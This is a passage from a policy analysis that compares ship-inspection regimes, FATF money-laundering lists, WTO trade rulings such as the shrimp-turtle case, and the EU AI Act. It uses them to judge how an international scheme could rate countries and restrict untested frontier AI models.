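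A freeze on new releases could work well for AI. It would be easier to impose than a complete ban because customers in member countries could keep using a holdout's existing models. Developers replace their models much more often than airlines open routes, so a freeze would begin to hurt them within months. However, it would not make the existing models any safer.

### Equal treatment for ships

A ship's owner registers it in a country, which then becomes responsible for its safety. Many owners choose Panama, Liberia or the Marshall Islands, even if they live elsewhere. Leakage is unusually easy in shipping because an owner can move a ship's registration to a less strict country by changing its papers.

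The main treaties on ship safety and marine pollution require members to give non-members' ships "no more favourable treatment" than members' ships. When a foreign ship enters a member's port, inspectors can hold it to the treaty's standards whether or not its flag country has accepted them. This is gentler than the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, because a careful owner's ship can pass inspection even under a non-member's flag.

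The Maritime Labour Convention of 2006, which covers seafarers' working conditions, contains a similar clause. The United States has not ratified the convention, so American ships risked delay or detention in the ports of countries that had. The US Coast Guard therefore set up a voluntary inspection programme, through which American owners can get a document showing that their ships meet the convention's standards.

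The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, also audits how well its members apply its rules. As Trager and colleagues note, the IMO cannot punish a country that does badly. But other countries can deny entry to that country's ships or detain them, and ships that call at its ports may face costly inspections and delays elsewhere.

Regional groups of countries share the inspection work. In Europe and Canada, the group is the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, which maritime authorities signed in 1982, four years after the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* spilled its oil on the coast of Brittany. Inspectors check a ship's certificates and look around the vessel, then inspect it more thoroughly if they find grounds for concern. They can then detain it until the owner makes repairs. In recent years they have done about 17,000 inspections a year and detained roughly 3 to 4 percent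 of the ships.

Inspectors concentrate on ships that seem risky because of their age, type, flag or owner's record. Under the system introduced in 2011, a low-risk ship could go two to three years between routine inspections, while a high-risk one was due for inspection every five or six months. Members could ban a ship from all of their ports if it had a poorly rated flag and had been detained repeatedly.

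For many years the Paris group sorted flags into white, grey and black lists. It compared each flag's detentions over three years with a benchmark rate of 7 percent and allowed a margin for chance. The limits depended on the number of inspections:

| Inspections in three years | White list | Black list |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Not possible | 5 or more detentions |
| 100 | 2 or fewer detentions | 12 or more detentions |
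| 1,000 | 56 or fewer detentions | 84 or more detentions |

A flag with only 30 inspections could not reach the white list even if inspectors had never detained one of its ships, because a clean record over so few inspections might be luck. Small samples would be a serious problem for AI ratings too, since a country with two or three frontier developers would never produce enough inspections for a statistical grade. Inspectors would have to judge the country's regulator directly, as the FAA does.

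Registries that compete for reputable owners have a commercial reason to stay on the white list, since ships under a white-listed flag are inspected less often. Owners of bad ships may leave a registry that becomes stricter. Since 2022, many old tankers carrying Russian oil have moved between small registries, and some have sailed under the flags of countries that never registered them. Because most of them deliver their cargo to Asia, European inspectors rarely get to board them in port.

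Losses of large ships have fallen from more than 200 a year in the early 1990s to a few dozen. Inspections probably helped, but so did better navigation, forecasting and ship design. Comparing accidents among inspected and uninspected ships does not show how much inspections helped, because inspectors choose the ships most likely to have an accident.

The same approach would suit AI models offered for sale in member countries, since a regulator could test a model from a country that has not joined exactly as it tests a domestic one. Models that are never offered there would escape testing, just as the tankers that avoid European ports escape inspection there.

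### How a country gets onto the money-laundering lists

The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to stop criminals from moving their profits through banks. It first published a list of uncooperative countries in 2000, and its current listing process dates from 2010.

A typical evaluation team has five experts, who spend about ten working days in the country (Lagarda and Verastegui, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, 2026). FATF members discuss the final report at least 27 weeks later. They can put a country with serious deficiencies on the grey list, officially called "jurisdictions under increased monitoring". The country's government makes a high-level political commitment to reform and receives an action plan with deadlines.

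Algeria made its commitment in October 2024, according to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). In February 2026 the FATF found that Algeria had substantially completed its plan. Inspectors then visited to check the reforms, and FATF (2026) announced Algeria's removal from the list in June, twenty months after the commitment. Other countries move much more slowly. In October 2026 the FATF expressed significant concern about Vietnam's progress and said it would consider further steps if Vietnam had not made tangible improvements by the next meeting, according to FIN-FSA's *International cooperation*.

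The FATF's black list is for countries that have failed to take sufficient action, and in October 2026 it contained Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that the FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but only asks for enhanced due diligence, or closer checks on customers and transactions, for Myanmar. It does not ask for these checks for countries on the grey list.

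Banks may still penalize a grey-listed country. A bank in a small country usually can't make dollar payments by itself, so it holds an account at a larger foreign bank, called a correspondent. Suppose a New York bank earns $200,000 a year from such an account and spends $120,000 on checking the payments. If the small country's grey-listing raises the cost of the checks to $250,000, the New York bank loses money on the account and will probably close it, even without an order from the US government.

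Lagarda and Verastegui describe a more automatic process, in which many banks use software that assigns each country a risk level and updates it when the FATF publishes its lists. A new listing can therefore trigger extra checks, lower lending limits or account suspensions at many banks on the same day.

Governments do play a part in this. The US Treasury's financial-crime agency tells American banks to consider the FATF's lists when they review their policies. Regulators also fine banks heavily for handling criminal money, and in 2012 HSBC agreed to pay American authorities $1.9 billion. Without the threat of such fines, the New York bank would have much less reason to pay for checks.

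### The cost of a grey-listing

The best-known estimate comes from two economists whose work the International Monetary Fund published. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, began with quarterly data on 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Missing data reduced the main sample to 81 countries, 28 of which had been on the grey list. The basic equation was:

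capital inflow = α × listing + β × other conditions + the country's usual level + error

The inflow is a percentage of quarterly GDP. The listing variable is 1 from three quarters before a listing to three quarters after, and 0 otherwise. The study estimates α, the change in inflow associated with a listing.

Deciding which other conditions to include is difficult. A country in economic trouble may lose foreign capital and also neglect its banking supervision, and a simple comparison would then mistake the lost capital for an effect of the list. Kida and Paetzold started with 2,842 possible variables, including interest rates, exchange rates, credit ratings and combinations of these. They used a machine-learning method called lasso, which drops variables that add little to a prediction. They ran it once to find the variables that best predicted capital inflows and again to find those that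 best predicted listing. The final regression included every variable chosen in either run.

They found that capital inflows fell by 7.6 percent of quarterly GDP when a country was grey-listed, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 4.6 to 10.5 percent. Direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans each fell by about 3 to 3.6 percent of quarterly GDP. For a country that produces $100 billion a year, or about $25 billion a quarter, the estimate implies a drop in inflows of about $1.9 billion in a quarter.

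The direction of the result was stable, but its size varied with the period counted. Kida and Paetzold found a drop of 4.8 percent when they counted one quarter on each side of the listing, and 8.2 percent when they counted four. Listings also made up only about 0.7 percent of the observations, so a few unusual countries could have strongly influenced the estimate. Adding artificial observations, or removing some of the others, produced similar estimates, but neither technique adds information about real listings.

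Lagarda and Verastegui used newer data on 86 countries, 45 of them grey-listed, and estimated a much smaller drop of 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. They also found that inflows fell suddenly, by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points, when the list was published, which helps to separate the effect of the list from earlier worries about the country. Countries recovered only 40 to 70 percent of the loss after leaving the list, perhaps because banks close correspondent accounts more easily than they reopen them.

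Julia Morse, a political scientist, found that grey-listing reduced cross-border bank inflows by about 15 percent. Because of missing data, her model included only ten of the 47 listed countries. When other researchers reran the analysis with all 47, the estimated drop shrank to less than 3 percent and was no longer statistically significant. They also tried a newer method and three other kinds of financial flow, and found no reliable effect.

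The larger sample is a good reason to doubt Morse's estimate of the size of the effect. The newer method is less conclusive than it first appears, because its margin of error for quarterly bank flows included a fall of about a third and a rise of about a quarter. Lagarda and Verastegui's smaller estimate is probably the best available. It fits reasonably well with a study of international payment messages, summarised by Kida and Paetzold, which found that listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer payments.

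The critics also interviewed people who help banks screen customers. These interviewees described dozens or even hundreds of competing lists, as well as detailed databases on individual clients. With these sources, banks have less need for a grade covering a whole country. A country's AI rating might similarly lose influence if cloud companies could examine a developer's safety record themselves.

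### New laws and unchanged conduct

Governments may reform because they expect a listing to hurt, regardless of how much it actually does. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Morse argues that banks and investors learn from a credible list which countries are risky, and that the loss of capital encourages those countries to comply. UCLA's summary of Morse's later book, *The Bankers' Blacklist*, adds that banks in listed countries then press their governments for new laws. Business groups in Thailand and the Philippines, for example, pushed for reform because they feared the lists.

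Morse concludes that this leads to deep and significant improvements in compliance. There is good evidence that countries change their laws, but less evidence that they stop money laundering. Lagarda and Verastegui cite research by Azinge-Egbiri and others that found listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance while damaging their economies. They also caution that a fall in capital inflows does not mean illicit activity has fallen.

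Banks can also comply formally but not in practice. In one set of experiments, researchers posing as suspicious customers asked banks around the world for accounts. Many banks offered to help, and telling them that the request broke FATF rules made no significant difference. Banks in the countries that dominate world finance were among the least compliant. The FATF's latest round of evaluations, which began in late 2025, puts more emphasis on whether a country's system works in practice.

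The costs fall mainly on poorer countries. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the drop in inflows occurred mainly in emerging and developing economies, especially those more open to trade and foreign capital. Other research they cite links grey-listing to lower foreign aid and lending by international institutions. When a correspondent bank closes an account, it hurts ordinary importers and families receiving money from abroad as well as any criminals. The FATF partly acknowledged this problem in October 2024, when it changed its criteria to focus on richer countries and those with larger financial sectors.

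The FATF has been more lenient with powerful countries. In 2016 it gave the United States its lowest rating for failing to make companies reveal their true owners, but did not put it on the grey list. Congress passed a law in 2021 to fix the problem, and the FATF raised the rating in 2024. In 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from the law's requirement to report their owners. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has not put it on the black list, despite repeated requests from Ukraine.

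The FATF does sometimes list rich countries, including Monaco, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, but no G7 country has been on its grey list. An AI body controlled by the countries with the leading developers would probably be similarly reluctant to fail one of those countries, where a bad grade would matter most.

### What made the ratings possible

In all three fields, the standards came before the ratings. The FAA could use ICAO rules that governments had been developing since the 1940s, and the FATF had eleven years to develop its standards before it published a list. Governments have no comparable standard for testing frontier models. If an AI body rated countries before one existed, its ratings would mostly reflect whether countries agreed with its founders.

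Inspectors also have access to what they need to see. Ships come to the inspectors, and a country that wants its airlines to fly to the United States has good reason to open its regulator's records. A FATF team can read laws and interview bankers in ten days. Establishing whether a regulator had competently tested a frontier model would take much longer and require technical staff who could repeat some of the tests. A holdout that did not need members' markets could refuse to let inspectors in.

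Finally, private firms impose part of the penalty out of self-interest. Companies that hire ships check inspection records because a detained ship delivers its cargo late. Banks avoid listed countries to spend less on checks and reduce the risk of fines. Cloud companies and insurers could similarly refuse to deal with AI developers from badly rated countries, but they would have little reason to turn away customers unless members made them liable for some of the harm those developers caused.

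## The shrimp import ban and the limits set by trade law

A ban on products from badly rated countries could break the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members have promised not to discriminate between one another's goods. The best guide to what these rules allow is the dispute over a United States ban on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles. The United States lost a WTO case over the ban in 1998. It kept the same statute but changed how it was applied, and won in 2001.

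### How the United States lost and then won

Shrimp trawlers also catch sea turtles, which drown if they can't surface. A turtle excluder device is a grid with an opening that lets turtles out of the net while most of the shrimp stay in. The US government required American trawlers to use the devices in 1987, after a voluntary programme had failed. Two years later Congress barred imports of shrimp caught with equipment that might harm turtles.

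A country could avoid the ban by getting a certificate from the US government. According to the WTO's 1998 appeal ruling, it could qualify by showing that its shrimp fishing posed no threat to turtles, or by adopting a turtle-protection programme comparable to the American one and keeping its accidental turtle catch to a comparable rate. Farmed shrimp was exempt wherever it came from.

At first the US government applied the ban only to countries around the Caribbean and the western Atlantic, and gave them three years to comply. In December 1995 a US court ordered it to apply the ban worldwide by the following May, which left Asian exporters about four months. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO.

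A WTO panel, which works like a trial court, ruled against the United States in May 1998 because it thought such bans threatened the whole trading system. In October the Appellate Body, which hears appeals on points of law, also ruled against the United States, but for much narrower reasons. It accepted that a government could make imports depend on how the exporting country regulated its fishermen. According to *Understanding the WTO*, the WTO's own guide, the United States lost because it had treated WTO members unequally.

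| What the Appellate Body criticised in 1998 | What the United States had changed by 2001 |
|---|---|
| Exporting countries had to adopt essentially the same programme | It accepted other programmes that were comparable in effectiveness |
| Shrimp caught with the devices was barred if the country had no certificate | It admitted individual shipments caught with the devices |
| It had negotiated seriously with countries in the Americas but not with the four complainants | It took part in talks on turtle protection with countries around the Indian Ocean and in South-East Asia |
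| Caribbean countries got more time and more technical help | It offered training to any country that asked |
| Countries it refused had no hearing, written reasons or appeal | It gave them preliminary findings, a chance to reply and reasons |

Malaysia argued that these changes were not enough because the United States should have concluded a treaty before imposing the ban. The Appellate Body disagreed on 22 October 2001, and Pruzin (2001) reported the decision as a victory for the ban. The United States had to make serious, good-faith efforts to negotiate a treaty, but it did not have to conclude one. Otherwise, any one country could have made the ban illegal by refusing to sign. This is probably the most useful part of the dispute for an AI agreement, since a holdout could not block an import requirement by staying away from the talks.

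Many governments disliked the approach from the start. *WTO Appellate Body assailed for usurping jurisdiction* (Raghavan, 1998) describes WTO members accusing the judges of taking over their rights and acting on political grounds. Their concern was reasonable, because the ruling let large importers set conditions on how other countries regulate their own industries.

The ban changed some fisheries. Thailand made the devices compulsory and was certified before the WTO ruled. India has been slower, and the United States has barred its wild-caught shrimp since about 2019. But most of the shrimp India sells to the United States is farmed and therefore exempt, so the ban puts little pressure on its government.

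Admitting individual shipments also weakened the pressure on governments. A country could fit turtle excluders only on the boats that fished for American customers, much as Chinese steelmakers could send their cleanest steel to Europe. American environmental groups sued over the shipment-by-shipment policy, but an appeals court upheld it in 2002. Trade law therefore favours judging each exporter separately, even where banning imports from the whole country might save more turtles.

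### The tests for an import requirement

Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which covers goods, WTO members must treat all their trading partners equally and must not favour domestic products over similar imports. The agreement also generally prohibits import bans and quotas (Garg, 2026, *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO*). A requirement about how a product was made usually conflicts with these rules, because a shrimp caught with a turtle device is the same product as one caught without it. The importing government therefore needs an exception.

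Article XX of the agreement lists policies that can justify breaking these rules. The United States relied on an exception for measures "relating to" the conservation of exhaustible natural resources, which also requires a government to restrict its own producers. The Appellate Body readily found that the United States met this requirement, since American trawlers had to use the devices too.

A safety test for AI does not conserve a natural resource, so it would probably need the exception for protecting human life or health. That exception is harder to satisfy because the measure must be "necessary". According to the appendix to the certification proposal by Trager and colleagues, WTO judges consider how important the goal is, how much the measure contributes to it and restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. The Appellate Body never decided whether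 the shrimp ban was necessary, so the American victory is weaker support for an AI ban than it may seem.

Even a measure that fits an exception must meet the conditions in the opening words of Article XX, called the chapeau. A government may not apply the measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or use it as disguised protection for domestic firms. The United States argued that a good environmental reason for treating countries differently should be enough to satisfy the chapeau. The Appellate Body rejected this because the chapeau would then add nothing to the exception.

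Governments have often failed these tests. Public Citizen, an American consumer group critical of the WTO, counted nine cases in which a government failed to show that its measure had a permitted aim. In seventeen, the government failed to show that the measure was necessary for that aim or sufficiently linked to it, and in twelve it failed the chapeau. Some of these measures were probably protectionist, so the count is not a reliable guide to how a carefully designed safety rule would fare. But it suggests that showing a permitted aim is seldom the difficult part.

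### Three versions of an AI rule

Suppose country A wants to keep out untested AI models, and country C has no testing law. One developer in C tests its models carefully anyway. A could write its rule in at least three ways:

| A's rule | Can the careful developer sell in A? | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Every model must pass a test by A's regulator or an approved laboratory | Yes | Strong, if A's own developers take the same test |
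| A accepts tests by equally effective foreign regulators and tests other models itself | Yes | Strong, if A judges every foreign regulator by the same criteria |
| A bars all models from countries without a certificate | No | Weak, because it resembles the shrimp ban before 1998 |

Trager and colleagues propose the last of these, yet they conclude in their appendix that the restrictions would probably be lawful if they were effective at reducing risk. They do not discuss the shrimp rulings there. Their conclusion seems too optimistic for a blanket ban, because A could restrict trade less by testing the careful developer's model instead of excluding it.

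A has a better argument when testing the model would not reveal the danger. Testing a chatbot would not show whether the developer keeps a stronger model for internal use or protects its weights from theft. Only a regulator with access to the company could check, so A could reasonably say that it needs a competent regulator in C. But A would still have to offer the developer some other way to show that it meets A's safety requirements, such as admitting inspectors chosen by A.

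The appendix also relies on the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which covers product requirements and encourages governments to base them on international standards. Trager and colleagues suggest that their proposed AI organization could write these standards. But in 2012 the Appellate Body refused to recognize a dolphin-protection agreement as an international standard-setting body because countries could join only by invitation. Standards written by a group limited to friendly countries would be open to the same objection.

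Newer trade agreements also limit regulators' access to source code. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada generally prohibits the three governments from demanding it as a condition of letting a company sell its software. Regulators may ask for it in a specific investigation or examination, but it is unclear whether that exception covers a routine safety test. Kristina Irion, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, warned in 2022 that such clauses could obstruct outside audits of algorithms.

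A's rule would also be hard to defend if A exempted a powerful country or did not test its own developers. The ban on arbitrary treatment could help members resist demands for an exemption like the American one from the minimum tax, because they could reply that granting it would expose the whole rule to challenge.

### AI in goods and AI as a service

Chips and robots with a model installed are goods. A chatbot that runs in country C and answers customers in country A over the internet is more likely to be a service, which the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers. WTO members have never settled whether downloaded software is a good or a service. Trager and colleagues acknowledge a debate over whether trade law covers AI, but assume it does because the Appellate Body has applied old commitments to new technologies before.

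Under the services agreement, each country lists the sectors it has opened to foreign suppliers. It must avoid quotas and treat foreign suppliers no worse than domestic ones only in those sectors, subject to any limits it wrote into the list. If A never opened the relevant sector, it could reserve its AI market for its own companies. But it would need a justification for excluding chatbots from C alone, because it must treat foreign countries equally even in sectors it has not opened, unless it listed an exemption.

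Most countries wrote their lists in the 1990s, so the lists don't mention chatbots. Many countries, including the United States and the EU's member states, opened computer services such as data processing, and judges might well decide that these include running an AI model. But a model that gives medical advice could instead come under medical services, which many governments kept closed.

An old trade commitment can cover more than a country intended, as the United States learned when Antigua challenged its restrictions on internet gambling. The United States had opened "other recreational services" to foreign suppliers and did not think this included betting. In 2005 the Appellate Body ruled that it did, and treated the ban on online supply as a quota of zero. It accepted that the ban could be necessary to protect public morals, but ruled against the United States because American law appeared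 to let domestic companies take online bets on horse races. An AI rule that exempted one group of domestic developers could fail for the same reason.

The WTO later authorised Antigua to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, a trivial sum for the United States, and the two countries have still not settled the dispute.

The services agreement also has exceptions for health and security. Bartels (2015) notes that its general exceptions have the same kind of chapeau as those for goods, so the shrimp rulings are relevant to both. But the agreement on technical barriers applies only to goods, so Trager and colleagues' argument about international standards is much less useful for online AI services, through which most people use frontier models.

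### The security exception

Both agreements let a government take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". Trager and colleagues offer this as a further defence. The United States has long argued that the words "it considers" leave the decision entirely to the government taking the action. If that were right, an AI coalition could call any ban a security measure and ignore the other tests.

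WTO panels have read the exception more narrowly, because it applies only in listed circumstances, such as trade in nuclear material, arms and military supplies, and measures taken during war or another "emergency in international relations". In 2019 a panel accepted Russia's restrictions on goods from Ukraine crossing Russian territory. But the panel decided for itself that an emergency existed, and asked whether the restrictions were plausibly connected to it.

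In 2022 other panels rejected the United States' claim that its tariffs on steel and aluminium were security measures, because a worldwide surplus of steel was not an emergency of this kind. The United States kept the tariffs and appealed, which prevented the rulings from taking effect.

By this reading, a government could more easily defend a ban on chips for a rival's armed forces than a ban on a friendly country's untested chatbot. China challenged the American chip controls at the WTO in December 2022, and the United States replied that national security was not a suitable subject for a trade dispute. No panel has considered whether the danger of an AI accident could be an emergency in international relations. Panels have looked for conflict or serious tension between states, so a technical hazard might not qualify until governments were already close to a crisis over it.

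The exception also covers action that the UN Charter requires for peace and security. A binding Security Council resolution on untested AI would therefore give members a strong legal basis for acting, but the United States and China could each veto it.

### Russia's case against the carbon charge

The EU's carbon charge on imports faces its first WTO case. Russia asked for consultations in May 2025. Squire Patton Boggs' *Russia Brings WTO Claims Against CBAM and Other Countries Express Serious Concerns* lists the method for calculating emissions, the default values and the verification requirements among the rules Russia is challenging. The EU declined to consult and in July 2026 blocked Russia's first request for a panel. EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* records the EU's argument that Russia could not expect WTO rules to improve its access to the EU market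 while waging war on Ukraine.

A government can block a request for a panel only once, so the WTO set up the panel on 25 September after Russia asked again. The EU will take part but communicate only with the panel, according to EUROMETAL's *WTO establishes CBAM dispute panel at Russia’s request* (2026). Thailand and 17 other countries and economies reserved the right to join as third parties, according to Bangkokbiznews' *‘รัสเซีย’เปิดศึกกติกาคาร์บอน‘ยุโรป ’ WTOสั่งสอบ‘CBAM–ระบบ ETS’* (2026). The case was still at an early stage in early December.

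Russia also claims that free emissions allowances for European industry are an illegal export subsidy. A sector qualifies for extra free allowances when its trade intensity multiplied by its emissions intensity exceeds 0.2. Suppose a sector has a trade intensity of 0.4 and emits 0.6 kilograms of carbon dioxide per euro of value added. The product is 0.24, so the sector qualifies. If it exported less and its trade intensity fell to 0.3, the product would be 0.18 and the sector would no longer qualify. Russia can therefore argue that exporting helps a sector qualify for the allowances. But imports also count towards trade intensity, and a factory in a qualifying sector gets its allowances even if it exports nothing, so the claim is far from certain to succeed.

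The design of the carbon charge draws heavily on the shrimp dispute. Importers can use a plant's own verified emissions, so the charge does not penalize a clean producer for its country's policies. Exporters in a country that cuts emissions through regulation get no deduction for a carbon price, but they owe less because they emit less. The mark-up on default values looks more vulnerable to legal challenge, as does any special flexibility for American exporters, which would be hard to reconcile with equal treatment.

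India's objections may matter more than Russia's, since the EU wants to keep trading with India. Euronews' *Europe's climate tax risks opening a new trade war with India* (2026) reported growing opposition to the charge in November, just before the UN climate conference. A ruling in the EU's favor would not end that dispute, because India objects to the legal details, the cost, and the EU acting alone.

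### What a ruling is worth without an appeals body

The Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocks the appointment of its judges. In February 2026 the United States blocked appointments for the 95th time, rejecting a proposal from 130 countries, as Kanth (2026) reports in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*. At the same meeting, it appealed a ruling that China had won against American clean-energy tax credits, although the Appellate Body has no judges to hear the appeal.

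Under WTO rules, governments cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending. A losing government can therefore block a ruling indefinitely by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges. The EU criticises this practice but has used it too. In September 2025 it appealed against a ruling on its duties on Indonesian biodiesel, according to Biofuels Digest's *EU appeals WTO's decision on Indonesian biodiesel* (2025).

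Some rulings still take effect. In August 2026 WTO members adopted a report on EU duties on Indonesian fatty acids, in which the EU had lost only a minor point about exchange rates. The EU did not appeal because the finding had no material effect on what it had to do, according to EEAS's *EU Statement at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 28 August 2026* (2026). Governments will find it easiest to accept rulings that require the least of them.

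The EU's palm oil dispute has had more serious consequences. The EU restricted how much palm-based biofuel could count towards its renewable energy targets, because growing more palm oil can lead to deforestation. Panels accepted the environmental aim but found faults in how the EU applied the rules, much as in the first shrimp case. The EU missed its February 2026 deadline to comply with the Indonesian ruling, and Indonesia asked for permission to retaliate by between $2.8 billion and $5.6 billion a year, according to World Trade Scanner. The EU sent the amount to arbitration. The European Commission adopted corrections in April, but the European Parliament objected to them in July.

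The EU, China and several other WTO members have agreed to send appeals between themselves to arbitrators. If China challenged an EU restriction on its AI models, the two could therefore get a binding ruling. The United States, Russia, India and Indonesia have not joined this agreement. If the United States won a panel ruling against an EU restriction on AI, the EU could block the ruling by appealing, and the United States could do the same if it lost.

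This gives members of an AI agreement more freedom to impose a legally doubtful backstop, but it also gives holdouts more freedom to retaliate. By threatening a "revenge tax", the United States got an exemption from the minimum tax within months, whereas the shrimp dispute took about five years to reach its final ruling. A lawful design would still help members keep the support of countries that want to follow WTO rules, including the EU, which would probably be reluctant to join a ban that its lawyers thought illegal.

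## The EU AI Act as a condition for entering a market

A government's AI rules are easiest to defend under trade law when they hold every model to the same requirement, wherever the developer is based. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, largely does this. A developer in San Francisco or Hangzhou that offers a powerful model in the EU has the same duties as one in Paris. The Act applies whether or not the developer's own government has acted, so it is not a secondary rule. It is still the closest thing to a working backstop in AI, because it covers any model sold in the EU, even if the developer's own government requires no safety tests.

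### Which foreign companies have to comply

The EU AI Act covers any company that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, even if the company has no office there (*Article 2*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). A general-purpose model, such as the kind behind chatbots, can do many different tasks.

The Act also covers foreign companies whose AI systems produce output used in the EU. Suppose a German employer sends job applications to a firm in India, which ranks them with a system it has never sold in Europe. The Indian firm has to comply because the employer uses the ranking in Germany.

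This second route applies to AI systems, but the duty to test dangerous models applies to companies that place models on the EU market. A developer that keeps its model out of Europe probably avoids the testing duty, even if a consultant in New York uses the model to write a report for a client in Brussels.

A company might build a model into a product and sell it in the EU even though the model's developer has clearly excluded that market. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in 2025, that company then counts as the model's provider and takes on the provider's duties. This closes a loophole, but a small software firm could not test somebody else's frontier model nearly as well as its developer could.

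The Act exempts AI used only for military or national security purposes, and models built and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

### Duties and penalties

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. Training DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model that MIRI's draft treaty would have banned, took less than a third of that. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if it considers the model capable enough.

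Developers of these models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use, according to Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists these risks, which include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from theft or attack.

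Under the Act, developers test the model themselves and release it without waiting for permission, which the licensing scheme that Trager and colleagues proposed would require. The Commission may check their work.

Before entering the EU market, a foreign developer must appoint a representative in the EU (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). The representative keeps the technical documents and answers the regulator's questions. This gives the Commission a contact in the EU, but there may be no assets there for it to seize.

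The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with sales of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. One with sales of €100 million could owe up to €15 million, since 3 percent of its sales is only €3 million.

The Commission can also ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*. These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one. If the larger developer in the example made €3 billion of its sales in Europe, a year's exclusion would cost it five times as much in sales as the maximum fine. The difference would be even greater for a company with no European assets, because the EU would struggle to collect a fine from it.

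### Who signed the code of practice

The Act describes these duties in general terms, so independent experts wrote a more detailed code of practice. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, explains that signing is voluntary and that companies can show they comply with the Act by following the code. Companies that don't sign must show compliance another way. The code has chapters on transparency and copyright, and a chapter on safety and security that applies only to the most advanced models.

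Kroet (2025) reports that 26 companies had signed by 1 August 2025, three weeks after publication. The Commission's list later shrank to 21 full signatories, but none of the large developers on it dropped off.

| Developer | Home country | Chapters signed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | United States | All three |
| Mistral AI | France | All three |
| xAI | United States | Safety and security only |
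| Meta | United States | None |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | China | None |

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and went well beyond the Act. xAI supported the safety chapter but objected to the rest, particularly the parts on copyright. The Chinese developers in the table gave no comparable public explanation.

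Signing the code is weak evidence that a company changed its practices. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published their own safety frameworks before the code existed, so they were agreeing to supervision of work they had mostly started already. Refusing to sign does not exempt Meta or DeepSeek from the Act.

### Products that Europe got late or not at all

Several companies have kept AI products out of Europe for a time:

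| Product | First release elsewhere | Release in the EU | Main reason given or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Privacy regulator's questions |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Privacy rules on training data |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | April 2025 | Competition rules |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | None in detail |

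Meta also refused to license the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 model to companies and individuals based in the EU, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. The Chinese developer Tencent published the weights of its Hunyuan models under a licence that excludes the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Anyone can still download the files, including people in Europe, so the licence mainly protects Tencent from some legal duties.

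The Act's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, so they cannot have caused any of the four delays in the table. Where companies gave a reason, they usually pointed to older European laws on privacy and competition. Still, the delays show that large developers will hold products back from a market of some 450 million people for months if they dislike the terms. Companies also have an interest in blaming regulators for products that weren't ready.

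Anthropic's Mythos is a different case, because the company restricted the model everywhere. EU officials sought access to it for months, until June 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Agence Europe reported that Anthropic had offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Commission could only ask for access at that point, but its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, pointed out that such requests would become mandatory in August.

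### Blocking DeepSeek

Some governments have gone further and refused entry to a model. In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The companies behind the chatbot had told the regulator that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, though people who already had it could reportedly keep using it. In June Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. Australia, Taiwan and the Czech Republic barred it from government devices or offices, which affects officials but not the general public.

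South Korea's regulator won more concessions from DeepSeek. It had new downloads suspended in February 2025, and they resumed in late April after DeepSeek rewrote its privacy notice and let users refuse to have their prompts used for training. DeepSeek could regain the market by meeting stated conditions, and these were easy to meet. The American chip controls have never offered China a similar way to regain access.

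There is little good evidence on whether use fell. One app-tracking firm counted about 190,000 daily users in South Korea in late January 2025 and fewer than 80,000 a week later. That drop came before the suspension, when curiosity about the new app was probably wearing off, so comparing use before and after the block would exaggerate its effect.

Italy's earlier block on ChatGPT is better documented. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers in other European countries after OpenAI withdrew the service there in the spring of 2023. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Over the same period, more people in Italy used tools that disguise their location. A national block on a website seems to inconvenience determined users and to deter mainly casual ones.

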